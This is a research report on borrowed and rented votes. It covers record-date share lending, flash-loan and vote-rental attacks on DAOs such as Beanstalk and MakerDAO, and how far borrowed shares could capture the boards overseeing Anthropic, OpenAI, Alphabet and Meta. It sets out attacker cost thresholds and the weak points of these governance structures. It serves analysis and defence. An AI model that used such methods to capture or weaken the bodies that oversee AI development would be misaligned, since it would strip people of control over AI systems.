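A large borrower can also create the shortage. On an average record date, about 19 per cent of the shares on offer are already on loan. Borrowing another 6 per cent of the company's shares would raise that proportion to about 46 per cent. Aggarwal and colleagues found that the proportion was near 50 per cent at companies whose shares cost more than 10 per cent a year to borrow. Those companies differ from the average in other ways, so the hypothetical borrower wouldn't necessarily pay 10 per cent, but it shouldn't assume it would pay only 0.5 per cent. At the companies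 with the fewest shares on offer, investors offered less than 2 per cent of the shares, so the loan would be impossible at any price.

People who want votes may buy shares instead when there are few to borrow. In a London School of Economics thesis, Wu found that institutions bought unusually large numbers of shares around record dates when there were fewer to borrow.

### Finding the date, and buying instead

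A borrower also has to know when the record date is. *The Distribution of Voting Rights to Shareholders* (Fos and Holderness, 2023) examined more than 100,000 record dates at American companies between 1996 and 2018. In 91 per cent of cases, the company announced the date only after it had passed. For contested elections, the figure was 55 per cent.

Carl Icahn, the investor who had opposed Perry at Mylan, seems to have been caught out by an unannounced record date in 2018. He bought 9.4 per cent of the insurer AmTrust while its chief executive was trying to take the company private. AmTrust had set a record date of 5 April but didn't announce it until 4 May. Icahn had started buying on 26 April, so none of his shares carried a vote on the deal.

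Some investors learn the record date early because the New York Stock Exchange requires companies to report it at least ten days ahead and sells the information to subscribers. For about 81 per cent of the meetings that Fos and Holderness could check, subscribers learned the date in advance and the public learned it afterwards. Trading patterns on Nasdaq, which has no such service, suggest that some investors learn the date early there too. Someone who knows only the approximate date can borrow for longer. As the table shows, borrowing for a month at 0.5 per cent costs about $123,000, so secrecy makes borrowing more expensive but not prohibitively so.

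Fos and Holderness also measured what votes cost in the stock market. Anyone who buys a share after the cutoff for owning it by the record date cannot vote it at the coming meeting. Nothing else about the share changes at the cutoff, so any fall in its price then should reflect the value of the vote. The average fall was 0.09 per cent, rising to 0.36 per cent for mergers, contested elections and other unusual votes, and 0.66 per cent when shareholders had made their own proposal.

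On a $50 share, a fall of 0.36 per cent is 18 cents. Someone who bought 6 million shares for their votes and sold them afterwards would lose about $1.1 million, more than fifty times the fee for borrowing them for five days at 0.5 per cent a year. The buyer would also need $300 million, and would probably push up the price while buying.

In a fierce contest the cost can be much higher. DuPont's shares fell by $5.82, about 8 per cent, over two days around the record date for a 2015 contest over board seats. Fos and Holderness treat this fall as the price of a vote. But Merrill Lynch downgraded the shares on one of those days, so part of the fall probably had nothing to do with voting.

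### Collateral and the law

Collateral is a bigger obstacle than the fee. American lenders normally require cash worth 102 per cent of the shares' value, or $306 million in the invented case. The borrower gets the cash back, with most of the interest it earned. But if the borrower has to raise the cash at two percentage points above the market rate, five days of borrowing costs another $84,000, four times the lending fee. A borrower without good credit may not be able to raise the money at all. Flash loans remove this obstacle because they need no collateral.

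American rules also restrict who can borrow. Regulation T, a federal rule on securities credit, allows many traders to borrow shares only for a short sale or to complete a failed delivery. It exempts brokers that serve many ordinary investors. Christoffersen and colleagues note that Britain had no equivalent rule.

A holding of 6 per cent is hard to keep secret, because American investors must report a stake when it passes 5 per cent. Icahn passed that level at AmTrust on 7 May 2018 and disclosed his holding ten days later. Such a report comes too late to stop a record-date loan, but it may come in time for a lawsuit, because an American company typically holds its meeting more than seven weeks after the record date.

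The punishment might be light, as Perry's small fine suggests. Christoffersen and colleagues quote a legal survey which found that American courts struck down no alleged case of vote buying between 1982 and 2001. A borrower would still have to allow for legal fees and the chance that a court would refuse to count the votes.

### When an attempt pays

An attempt is worthwhile for the borrower if

*p* × *B* > *F* + *C* + *q* × *L*

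Here *p* is the chance that the borrowed votes change the result, and *B* is what the borrower gains if they do. The lending fee is *F*, and the cost of raising the collateral is *C*. The borrower has a chance *q* of getting caught and would then lose *L*.

In the invented case, *F* is $20,500 and *C* is about $84,000. If the borrower has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, at a cost of $5 million, the legal risk adds $500,000. That is by far the largest item in the total of about $604,000. If the borrowed votes have an even chance of changing the result, the attempt pays once the borrower stands to gain more than about $1.2 million. At GameStop's lending rate, that threshold would be about $9.4 million. Perry stood to make $28 million from the Mylan merger, which is more than either threshold.

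The even chance is generous, because the borrower must commit weeks before the meeting, when it may not know how others will vote or exactly what is on the ballot. Most corporate votes aren't close. In the data that Fos and Holderness used, only 2.3 per cent passed or failed by no more than 10 per cent of the company's shares, though the figure for contested elections was 11.5 per cent. If a borrower picked a vote at random and had a 2.3 per cent chance of changing the result, it would need to gain more than $26 million from the change to justify spending the same $604,000. Knowing which votes will be close can therefore save a borrower far more than a lower loan fee would.

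## What happened when votes could be borrowed through software?

Legal risk and collateral were the two largest costs of borrowing votes in the invented case. A borrower can avoid collateral, and often much of the legal risk, when the votes are on a blockchain, a shared record of transactions that many computers keep in sync. Blockchains can run programs, and DAOs use these programs to hold money, count votes and act on the result.

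### From token to action

A DAO issues governance tokens that people can trade, and each token usually carries one vote. One vote per person would be hard to enforce, because blockchain accounts don't have names attached and one person can open thousands of them.

In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) describe the usual voting procedure. A holder with enough tokens submits a proposal, often with software attached that will move money or change the DAO's rules. After a delay, the system takes a snapshot of everyone's balance, which works like a record date, and voting opens. The proposal passes if it wins a majority and reaches a quorum, a minimum level of support or participation. In some DAOs the attached software then runs automatically, without a director's signature, either at once or after a time lock.

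Few token holders vote. Feichtinger and colleagues found that holders voted with an average of 5 per cent of all tokens in the DAOs they measured. Many DAOs count only tokens that holders have registered beforehand. In 32 of 36 such DAOs, holders had registered less than half of the eligible tokens, according to Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2026) in *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations*.

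A flash loan lets someone borrow without collateral, provided they repay within the same transaction. If they don't, the blockchain cancels the whole transaction, including the loan and everything the borrower did with it, so the lender doesn't need to know who the borrower is. *Flash loans, flash attacks, and the future of DeFi* (2023), a post on the Bank of England staff blog Bank Underground, calls these loans nearly "risk free" for both sides. The borrower pays a processing charge up front, but pays the lender's commission only if the transaction succeeds.

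A flash borrower needs almost no money and can make the whole transaction depend on winning the vote, whereas an ordinary borrower has to raise the collateral first and pays even if the vote is lost. Flash loans aren't especially cheap, though. *The Decentralized Financial Crisis* (Gudgeon, Perez and colleagues, 2020) reports that one large lender charged 0.09 per cent per loan in February 2020. On the $300 million of shares in the invented case, that would be $270,000, more than twice the cost of borrowing the shares for five days and financing the collateral.

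### Two warnings at MakerDAO

MakerDAO ran the largest lending system on Ethereum, the main blockchain for such systems. Users deposited ether, Ethereum's currency, and borrowed a digital token designed to stay worth one dollar. Holders of MakerDAO's governance token, MKR, voted for a program by locking up their tokens in support of it. The program with the most locked tokens controlled the deposits, which were worth about $470 million in February 2020.

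Gudgeon and colleagues worked out how many votes an outsider would need to take control of MakerDAO. Voting never closed, so new software could replace the current version as soon as more tokens backed it. The current version had 76,000 MKR behind it in early February, but support often fell below 50,000 MKR, then worth $27.5 million. This was partly because holders took time to move their tokens whenever a new version replaced an old one, which briefly split the vote. MakerDAO had set the delay before a result took effect to zero, so the outsider could have taken 17 times the price of the votes before anyone responded.

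An earlier blog post had described the basic danger. Gudgeon and colleagues added that an attacker could use flash loans instead of the $27.5 million and pay only a processing charge of about $15. Flash lenders didn't yet have enough to lend, so the risk was still theoretical. The researchers told MakerDAO about the weakness on 7 February and about flash loans on 18 February. Three days later, MakerDAO announced a 24-hour delay. In March the security firm OpenZeppelin (2020) warned that many other systems also relied on the assumption that no outsider could suddenly hold a large stake.

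By October the delay was down to 12 hours. An Israeli start-up called B.Protocol wanted access to MakerDAO's price data and was tired of waiting for approval. On 26 October, CoinDesk reported, it borrowed 13,000 MKR, worth about $7 million, used them to vote for its own proposal and returned them almost instantly. Its founder, Yaron Velner, thought the proposal would probably have passed without them. He later wrote in a MakerDAO forum thread, *[Urgent] Flash Loans and securing the Maker Protocol*, that he had hoped to start a technical discussion and regretted not raising the problem more responsibly.

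MakerDAO responded within days. Its *Executive Vote* (2020) proposed a 72-hour delay and the removal of two emergency powers that bypassed it, since a flash borrower could have used them too. This meant MKR holders could no longer freeze faulty prices quickly. The proposal passed, and in December MakerDAO proposed a narrower fix that would let it restore those powers. Voters would have to keep their tokens locked until at least the next block (the next batch of transactions added to the blockchain). This would prevent people from voting with flash loans, but not with loans that last an afternoon. Some forum members wanted to lock tokens for a day or a week to deter ordinary borrowing as well. Others worried that longer locks would discourage voting.

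### Beanstalk's emergency rule

Beanstalk, another Ethereum project, issued a token called Bean that was also supposed to stay at one dollar. It gave votes to people who deposited money and counted the votes they held at the time of the count. Under an emergency rule, holders of two-thirds of the votes could immediately carry out a proposal that had been public for a day.

On 17 April 2022 an attacker used about $1 billion in flash loans to gain more than two-thirds of the votes in Beanstalk and pass a proposal that emptied its reserves. Deposits created new votes, so an outsider could reach two-thirds by adding two votes for every existing one, without persuading or paying any current voter. At an ordinary company, a stranger can't create new shares by depositing cash.

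The one-day wait didn't help because it came before the vote. Beanstalk's users could see the proposal, but not the attacker's votes, which didn't exist until they were used. Immunefi's *Hack Analysis* blames the lack of a delay between the vote and its execution. Beanstalk's leaders blamed the way votes were counted, and The Paypers quotes their admission that Beanstalk "did not use a flash loan resistant measure". Counting votes as they stood on an earlier date would have stopped this attack, whereas a delay after the vote would have stopped it only if somebody had used the time to intervene.

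The Verge reported that community members had asked Beanstalk's founders about this kind of attack before it happened, and that the founders dismissed their concerns. A security firm had audited the code, but Beanstalk added the vulnerable part after the audit.

Published figures for the attack vary because they measure different things. The emergency rule required two-thirds of the votes, while *Balancing Security and Liquidity*, a student paper by Wango, Pu and colleagues (2025), puts the attacker's share at 80 per cent. The usual figure of $182 million is Beanstalk's total loss, which includes its own tokens at their value before the attack. The attacker kept much less. *Beanstalk Governance Exploit* (2022), the report by the development team, Beanstalk Farms, counted about $77 million in stolen assets other than Beanstalk's tokens, and CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* puts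 the profit at $76 million. A security firm that listed 36 million Beans among the takings gave an early estimate of about $80 million. With the reserves gone, each Bean soon fell from a dollar to about ten cents.

The attack cost Beanstalk and its users more than twice what it earned the attacker. Someone deciding whether to capture an institution has no reason to count the losses to others, so even a small private gain may motivate them to do great harm.

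### Slower ways to hold votes briefly

Feichtinger and colleagues sorted 28 incidents by method, and eight incidents used more than one. In 14, the attacker controlled a large number of tokens, which they had bought, borrowed or already owned. Nine exploited faulty code, and nine relied on misleading voters or on weaknesses in the way people use voting systems. Four involved bribery, a category that includes renting votes. Security audits looked almost entirely for faulty code, so they would not have revealed most of these problems.

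Ordinary token loans leave more time for a response than flash loans. In early 2022 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun reportedly borrowed a large amount of MKR to influence a MakerDAO vote. Other people noticed, and he returned the tokens without voting. A few days later, a similar attempt at Compound, another lending DAO, also failed. Feichtinger and colleagues describe both as alleged attempts, and a loan alone doesn't prove how the borrower meant to use the votes. Still, the response to Sun's loan shows one advantage of a blockchain, which is that anyone can see a large block of tokens move before a vote. British Land's shareholders couldn't see Laxey's borrowing this way.

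Indexed Finance, a DAO for managing investment portfolios, had lost most of its following by November 2023, but it still controlled some valuable tokens. On 16 November an attacker bought governance tokens, proposed taking control of the DAO's assets, voted for the proposal and sold the tokens, within ten hours. A founder appealed for help, and enough holders voted against the proposal to defeat it narrowly. Anyone could have cancelled the proposal once the attacker sold the tokens, because the attacker then held fewer than a sponsor needed, but nobody did.

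The remaining members then proposed locking the assets away permanently to prevent theft. A second attacker arrived on 22 November with more tokens than the first and enough votes to win. But this attacker had bought the tokens after voting opened on the members' plan, so they didn't count in that vote, and the members' plan would take effect first. Neither side wanted the assets locked away, so they negotiated through messages attached to blockchain transactions, and the attacker withdrew in return for about $10,000. Afterwards the DAO handed control of the assets to a group of former contributors who must approve transactions jointly.

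Both attackers bought their tokens, so they risked losing money if the price fell. The first attacker faced that risk for only a few hours. A longer voting period wouldn't have increased it, because the attacker could have voted on the first day and sold straight away.

### Votes for rent

Colebrander and Nave's *An Analysis of the Role of Vote Buying in DAO Governance* describes LobbyFi, a service that collects votes from token holders who don't want to use them. The holders keep their tokens and can withdraw the votes at any time. For each proposal, LobbyFi sells the votes as a single block, at a fixed price or by auction, and shares the income with the holders. Because the buyer never receives the tokens, the buyer posts no collateral and has no economic interest in the outcome.

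In April 2025 LobbyFi sold votes in an election for three seats on the Oversight and Transparency Committee of Arbitrum, a large network built on top of Ethereum. The committee supervises OpCo, a company that works for Arbitrum's DAO, and approves OpCo's budgets and larger spending. A buyer paid 5 ether, or about $10,000, for 19.3 million votes, according to CryptoSlate's *User spends $10k to control $6.5M in votes on Arbitrum DAO*. That is about a twentieth of a cent per vote, while buying the tokens would have cost more than $6.5 million.

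LobbyFi based its price on what a seat was worth to the winner. In its forum post *OpCo*, LobbyFi valued a year's pay and bonus at about 66 ether. It also judged the sale safe because the Arbitrum Foundation had already approved the candidates. But its valuation left out what a company supervised by the committee might gain from having a friend on it.

The votes went to a candidate who said he had not asked for them. They lifted him into the top five out of twelve, but there were only three seats. In *DAO Discussion*, a thread on Arbitrum's forum, one group of delegates pointed out that the same votes could have decided a place if there had been five. Another delegate thought elections like this one were the most exposed to rented votes, because a buyer could put the whole block behind one person and the ballots stayed secret until the end. In a yes-or-no vote with a high turnout, 20 million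 votes would matter less.

Later that year blockful, a security firm, rented LobbyFi votes for itself in the election for Arbitrum's Security Council. The council has twelve members, nine of whom must agree to an emergency change. blockful's *[DAO Discussion] Governance Security* announced the purchase within minutes and promised that the firm would resign if elected. The votes cost 1.4 ether, whereas blockful later estimated that guaranteeing a seat would take $8.5 million of tokens. Delegates with unused votes pushed blockful out of the top six, and it wasn't elected. One critic accused the firm of creating the emergency it wanted to be paid to study. The test shows that voters can respond to rented votes, at least when the buyer announces the purchase while voting is still open.

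Arbitrum delegates expected a ban on vote rental to make the trade harder to see, so few wanted one. Some proposed limiting the votes a candidate could receive from a single source, and others wanted to pay token holders to keep their votes active. When the oversight committee came up for election again in July 2026, ballots were still secret and voters could still give all their votes to one candidate. OpCo, the company the committee supervises, checked the candidates for conflicts of interest.

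AI agents already take part in one rental scheme. Event Horizon, which Colebrander and Nave also describe, pays token holders to hand over their votes. About 200 membership passes control the pooled votes, and a majority of the passes that take part decides how to cast the whole pool. Each pass comes with an AI agent that can advise its owner or vote on its own within limits the owner sets. If only a few passes take part, a few agents could direct a large number of votes that neither they nor their owners paid for.

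### The takeovers of 2026

Blockaid's *Governance Takeovers* counts at least seven takeovers between June and early August 2026, with combined losses of about $22 million. Blockaid sells software that blocks malicious proposals, so it has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But BonkDAO, the largest victim, also estimated its loss at $20 million, according to Rekt's *BonkDAO*. That loss is about nine-tenths of Blockaid's total.

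BonkDAO managed the treasury of a joke currency on the Solana blockchain. Its proposals needed support from only 1 per cent of all tokens and took effect as soon as voting closed. An attacker presented a proposal as a reward for people who voted yes, hid a transfer of treasury funds in it and spent about $4.4 million on tokens to vote with. It passed on 6 July with three yes votes. About an hour later the attacker began selling the tokens, for a reported $5.3 million. The two figures aren't quite consistent, but they suggest the attacker recovered most or all of the money spent on votes.

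In some other cases the votes cost almost nothing. White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* describes a takeover on Neutron, a blockchain that was shutting down. Whale Alert's *Term Labs governance attack drains $8.5M* (2026) gives the price of the votes in the August attack on Term Finance's lending platform. Another case, reported by Blockaid, involved BarnBridge, an older lending project.

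| Target | Cost of votes | Amount taken | Taken per dollar spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BonkDAO | $4.4 million | $20 million | $4.50 |
| Neutron projects | $20,200 | $1.8 million | $89 |
| BarnBridge | $600 | $777,000 | $1,300 |
| Term Labs | $951 | $8.5 million | $8,900 |

A token's price falls when people lose interest in a project, but its votes may still control old deposits, or permissions that users gave years ago and forgot. An attacker hardly needs to borrow when enough votes for control cost less than a laptop. Most of these attackers seem to have bought their tokens, so the cases are stronger evidence about cheap votes than about loans. However, Blockaid reports one flash-loan takeover, at the project Unicly, more than six years after the MakerDAO warning.

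Large, active DAOs are harder to capture. Feichtinger and colleagues found that no DAO in their sample had enough tokens for sale on the two biggest decentralised exchanges to outvote all the registered tokens, and only two had enough to match the usual turnout. Those figures leave out other exchanges, where BonkDAO's attacker bought tokens.

The Neutron attacker took control of projects holding $9.5 million but got away with less than a fifth of it, because network operators intervened. Neutron's operators halted the network. Operators of the Cosmos Hub, a connected network, then halted it for about a day and moved much of the money out of the attacker's account. They could do this only because a small group had the power to override the system.

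### What companies have that these DAOs lacked

Only people who hold a company's shares on its record date can vote them, so most loans lasting a few seconds are useless for voting. American companies are also protected by a rule requiring investors to disclose stakes above 5 per cent, and by courts that can refuse to count disputed votes. Most DAO attackers used anonymous accounts, which makes them hard to sue. Companies also can't vote the shares in their own treasuries, whereas Pahari and colleagues found one DAO that allowed votes with its treasury tokens and five that allowed votes with tokens staff had not yet earned.

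The most important difference from shareholder elections may be that, in the worst DAO cases, a single vote moved the money directly. Directors elected by shareholders still have to act before any money moves.

An AI oversight body with transferable votes could easily have low turnout too. It would be exposed to flash loans only if it put its votes on a blockchain and counted them instantly. It would also choose whether to carry out decisions automatically. If Lantern's computers dropped a safety test the moment a vote closed, a developer could release a model before anyone had read the result of the vote.

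But a captured election can do lasting harm even when nothing is executed automatically. A seat on Arbitrum's oversight committee lasts a year, and the three elected members help choose two more. Someone who rented enough votes for a week could influence the committee for a year.

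## Could borrowed shares decide who governs an AI company?

Nobody could currently take over the board of Anthropic, OpenAI, Alphabet or Meta by borrowing shares. At each company, a trust, a nonprofit or one or two founders choose most of the directors, using special votes that are never lent out. The boards matter because they appoint the chief executive and can limit what the company builds. Borrowed shares could still influence a board in unusual conditions. Anthropic, which listed on the stock market in November 2026, is the best company to examine for those conditions.

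### Anthropic's five kinds of share

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and some of its existing shareholders sold 980 million Class A shares at $83 each, as Anthropic (2026) announced the day before trading began. Investors can lend these shares like those of any other listed company. But Class A is only one of five share classes in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed with the SEC in October.

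| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | None |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires them | Yes |
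| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only | None |

General votes cover most questions that go to shareholders, including the election of directors the Trust does not choose. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), from the day before the company set its share price, kept the same division of powers.

Anthropic created the Trust to keep the company to its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original design, in which the Trust chose one of five directors and its share would grow to a majority as time passed or Anthropic raised more money. The Trust now chooses four of seven.

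The Trust has places for five trustees. In October 2026 it had four, including Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank, and the chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity. The trustees pick their own successors, so there is no election in which an outsider could use borrowed votes. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the trustees have no authority over Anthropic's daily management or strategy and work mainly through the directors they choose.

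This leaves three seats that Class A shares might help to fill. Whether they can depends on the seven founders.

### When the founders agree

If a borrower obtained every existing Class A share and voted them all against the founders, the founders would still win by 50.1 per cent to 49.9. Popular AI points out that Anthropic can issue any number of new Class A shares without reducing the founders' percentage of the vote. Anthropic warned investors in the October filing that Class A holders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote.

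Under the Shapley measure, a voter with more than half of the votes decides every result, so a borrower has no reason to pay for Class A votes while the founders agree. The likely exception is a charter amendment that would harm the rights of Class A shares, because Delaware law gives a class of shares its own vote on such amendments. Someone with enough borrowed Class A shares could block such an amendment, much as a small minority blocked the Henderson Investment buyout in Hong Kong, but could not force one through.

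While this protection keeps Class A holders from changing any result, they may have little reason to study the ballot or recall shares they have lent. After several years of this, few of them might be paying attention when their votes could change a result.

### When the founders are deadlocked

The founders hold Class F through a jointly owned company, the Founder LLC, and a majority of them must agree on how to vote it. If no majority agrees, Class F generally votes in the same proportions as Class A, according to Popular AI and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*. A borrower who won 51 per cent of the Class A vote would then also get 51 per cent of the Class F vote, so the founders' shares wouldn't counter the borrowed votes.

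Seven people can't split evenly on a yes-or-no question if they all vote. They can deadlock only if someone abstains, an election has several candidates, or a departure leaves an even number of voters. If six founders each voted by tossing a coin, they would tie 31 per cent of the time. Founders who have run a company together for years will tie far less often, because they usually agree more than chance would predict and can keep talking until somebody concedes.

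Class A shares are difficult to borrow for now because few are in circulation. Lichtenberg reports that the seven founders each own about 240 million, or roughly 1.7 billion in total. Someone who borrowed all 980 million shares from the public offering would have fewer Class A votes than the founders combined. In a deadlock, though, the founders would presumably vote on opposite sides. More shares will also become available to borrow as employees and early investors sell.

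Suppose the market has grown, holders vote 7 billion of the 10 billion Class A shares, and the borrower's preferred candidates are behind by 350 million votes. The borrower would need to borrow slightly more than 350 million shares, worth about $29 billion at the offer price, from holders who would not otherwise vote. At the rates in the earlier invented case, borrowing them for five days would cost about $2 million in lending fees and $8 million for the collateral. The borrower would hold about 3.5 per cent of the class, below the 5 per cent reporting level.

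Ten million dollars is little compared with the value of a company worth more than a trillion. Finding $30 billion in collateral would be much harder, and few organisations could do it unnoticed. The borrower would also have to commit by the record date, possibly weeks before anyone knew that the founders would disagree. If there were a 1 per cent chance of both a deadlock and a vote close enough for the borrowed shares to change the result, each attempt would be worthwhile only if success gained the borrower more than $1 billion.

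A borrower who succeeded would win at most three of the seven board seats, because the Trust would still choose the other four. A vacancy among the Trust's seats can narrow that margin. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops, describes the board in early October as having one empty Trust seat, three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others. Under the charter of the time, the chief executive broke ties, but only if he was also a director. A borrower who captured all three non-Trust seats and left him without one could have stalled such a board until the Trust filled its vacancy. The founders could take the seats back at the next annual election if they had settled their quarrel by then.

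Under Delaware law, directors must approve a merger or charter amendment before shareholders vote on it. Even a borrower with a large Class A majority would therefore need support from directors chosen by the Trust to begin either one.

### After the founders' share ends

Class F disappears after the Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days, so five founders would have to leave first. The share still exists during those 90 days, and a company can set a record date and hold a meeting in that time. But any disagreement between the two remaining founders would be a deadlock.

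Once Class F is gone, Class A holders alone decide general votes. Borrowed shares would then work as they do at an ordinary listed company, at least for the seats outside the Trust's control. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, notes that the board would also divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would reduce how many seats a borrower could win at one meeting.

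The supply of votes may grow over the same period, because Class N shares generally turn into Class A when the holder sells or transfers them to an unrelated buyer. Anthropic has put 846.8 million of them, about 5 per cent of the company, into its Public Benefit Fund. Each share that the fund sells to an outsider will gain a vote. A share loan also transfers ownership, so if Anthropic's charter counts a loan to an unrelated borrower as such a transfer, Amazon or Google could create votes by lending nonvoting shares. The change would be permanent, because Class A shares don't convert back.

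Some large shareholders will have reasons to vote that have little to do with Anthropic's share price. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to finance its payments, bought about $1 billion of Anthropic stock on 20 November. A supplier can gain when Anthropic buys more equipment, even if the purchase is bad for other shareholders. That gain is an example of *G*, the outside gain, although here it belongs to an investor with a real and possibly lasting stake.

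With Class F gone, the Trust would be the main barrier to a borrower. It could keep its four directors in place no matter how the Class A holders voted, as long as the Trust survived.

### Who can end the Trust

Anyone who could terminate the Trust would not need to win board seats. Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate it. In June 2026, Fortune (2026) described a paper by Fried and Reiter that compared the bodies protecting the missions of OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried and Reiter considered Anthropic's arrangement better because its investors had this power.

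Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a reference page whose entries are checked by an AI model, gives figures from an earlier version of Anthropic's charter. According to the page, holders of 85 per cent of the voting power could change the terms that protected the Trust from November 2025, and the threshold before then was 75 per cent. In both periods, an alternative route relied partly on the founders' shares. These figures are second-hand, and the power to change the charter may differ from the power to terminate the Trust, which Fried and Reiter discussed.

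A borrower would have struggled to use either threshold. Anthropic's shares had no public market at the time, so there was no ordinary supply to borrow. A high threshold also makes votes much more useful for blocking a change than for passing one. If ending the Trust takes 85 per cent of all votes, a borrower with slightly more than 15 per cent can prevent it.

Anthropic changed its charter in September 2026, before the listing. According to loops, the new version contained no clause that let other shareholders override the Trust. Class T could become ordinary stock only if the Trust and large majorities of several other classes agreed. loops concluded that any power to dissolve the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, a private contract that Anthropic had not published by early October. loops presumed that the agreement gave this power to some large majority of shareholders.

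The listing then added Class F, and the rule on which votes count now matters at least as much as the percentage required. If a vote to end the Trust counted all general votes together, Class A holders could supply at most 49.9 per cent. They would need the founders' support to reach 75 or 85 per cent, so borrowing shares would not be enough while the founders were opposed. In a deadlock, however, Class F votes would split in the same proportion as Class A votes, so 85 per cent of the Class A vote would become 85 per cent of the whole. The danger would be greater if Class A voted separately, or if the charter counted only votes cast, since low turnout would then help a borrower.

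Founders and employees have a more practical way to check the Trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the October filing that together they can overrule it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report, describes one such check. When the Trust appoints the "designated" director among its four directors, or removes them without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse and put the matter to an employee vote. KSL reports that Daniela Amodei, a founder and Anthropic's president, sits on that committee.

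An employee vote is difficult to influence by borrowing shares. An outsider would have to win over Anthropic employees or get enough supporters hired there, and either would take much longer than a five-day loan.

KSL reports that Anthropic's filing also provides for the Class T share disappearing or passing to someone who does not support the company's mission, in which case directors would still have to follow the provisions on public benefit. But a legal duty to balance profit against public benefit leaves directors a lot of discretion. New directors could relax a safety policy and honestly believe they had balanced the two.

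### OpenAI, Alphabet and Meta

Borrowed shares would give a borrower even less control over OpenAI. The OpenAI Foundation appoints, and can replace, all the directors of the company that develops and sells OpenAI's models. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the Foundation owned only about a quarter of that company, but its power over the board came from special rights and did not depend on the size of its stake. The Foundation is a nonprofit, so it has no shares of its own for anyone to borrow.

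These rights rest partly on an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, the states' chief legal officers, who reviewed the reorganisation. A critic quoted by Fortune thought OpenAI might ask them to change the agreement if the structure made a stock-market listing difficult. If that happened, investors would have weakened the Foundation without voting, by offering less for the company's shares.

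Alphabet and Meta have no separate body to protect a mission. Alphabet, which owns Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, has Class A shares with one vote, Class B shares with ten and Class C shares with none. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, own most of Class B, which has given them slightly more than half of all votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg also holds shares with ten votes each, which give him a majority.

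| Company | Who chooses most directors | What borrowed shares could win |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | No seats while the founders agree; at most three of seven otherwise |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | No seats |
| Alphabet | Page and Brin, if they vote together | No seats while they keep a majority |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | No seats while he keeps a majority |

The founders of Alphabet and Meta could lose control more easily than Anthropic's founders. A Class B share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it, and loses nine of its ten votes. A founder with 51 per cent of the votes, all from Class B shares, would fall below half by selling less than 4 per cent of those shares. Anthropic's founders could give away almost all their Class A shares and still cast 50.1 per cent of the votes through Class F.

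A founder with slightly less than half the votes would still be hard for borrowers to defeat. If the founder held 49 per cent and many small holders had the rest, the founder would decide the result 96 per cent of the time under the Shapley formula. To win, a borrower would need almost every other voter to turn out and oppose the founder. The risk becomes serious only if the founder's share falls much further, or if two founders with a joint majority, such as Page and Brin, take opposite sides.

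### Blocking borrowers by trusting a few people

These structures keep borrowed votes out by separating control from ownership, but borrowed votes are dangerous because they also separate the two. The Founder LLC has 50.1 per cent of Anthropic's general votes and no financial stake of its own. The seven founders own Class A shares, which on Lichtenberg's figures total about a tenth of the company. Without special shares, that stake would give them only a limited voice, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO*. Each founder has pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2 per cent of the company and the same 50.1 per cent of the general votes.

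Anthropic requires the trustees to have no financial interest in the company, so on a strict reading of the definition they are entirely empty voters. But a trustee who makes a bad appointment has to deal with the consequences while in office, is publicly named, and has a legal duty to the Trust's purpose. A record-date borrower has no such duty and may have returned the shares before the vote. The trustees' lack of a financial interest is a benefit, because Anthropic wants someone to be able to choose safety when it costs shareholders money.

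Fried and Reiter object that a body like this answers to nobody who has money at stake. If the trustees or the OpenAI Foundation's directors choose badly, investors bear the loss and can't vote them out. They therefore valued Anthropic's supermajority rule, though they did not think it resolved the conflict between mission and investors.

Fortune's account of their argument also draws on the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's. When the consumer-goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the two agreed that an independent board would protect the ice-cream maker's social mission. In 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in Israeli-occupied territory. Unilever disagreed, and the next year it sold the Israeli business to a local company that kept selling in the territory. The board sued. Although investors who disliked the board's politics could not remove it, the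 board could not enforce its decision because Unilever controlled the assets.

Research on founder control is mixed. Hu and Black's review linked it to lower market values, but Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that technology companies that went public since 1980 with more than one class of stock beat comparable shares by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Neither comparison proves that the voting structure caused the difference, because successful founders can demand extra votes more easily than struggling ones. Both also measure returns to shareholders, which can be high even when a company puts everyone else's safety at risk.

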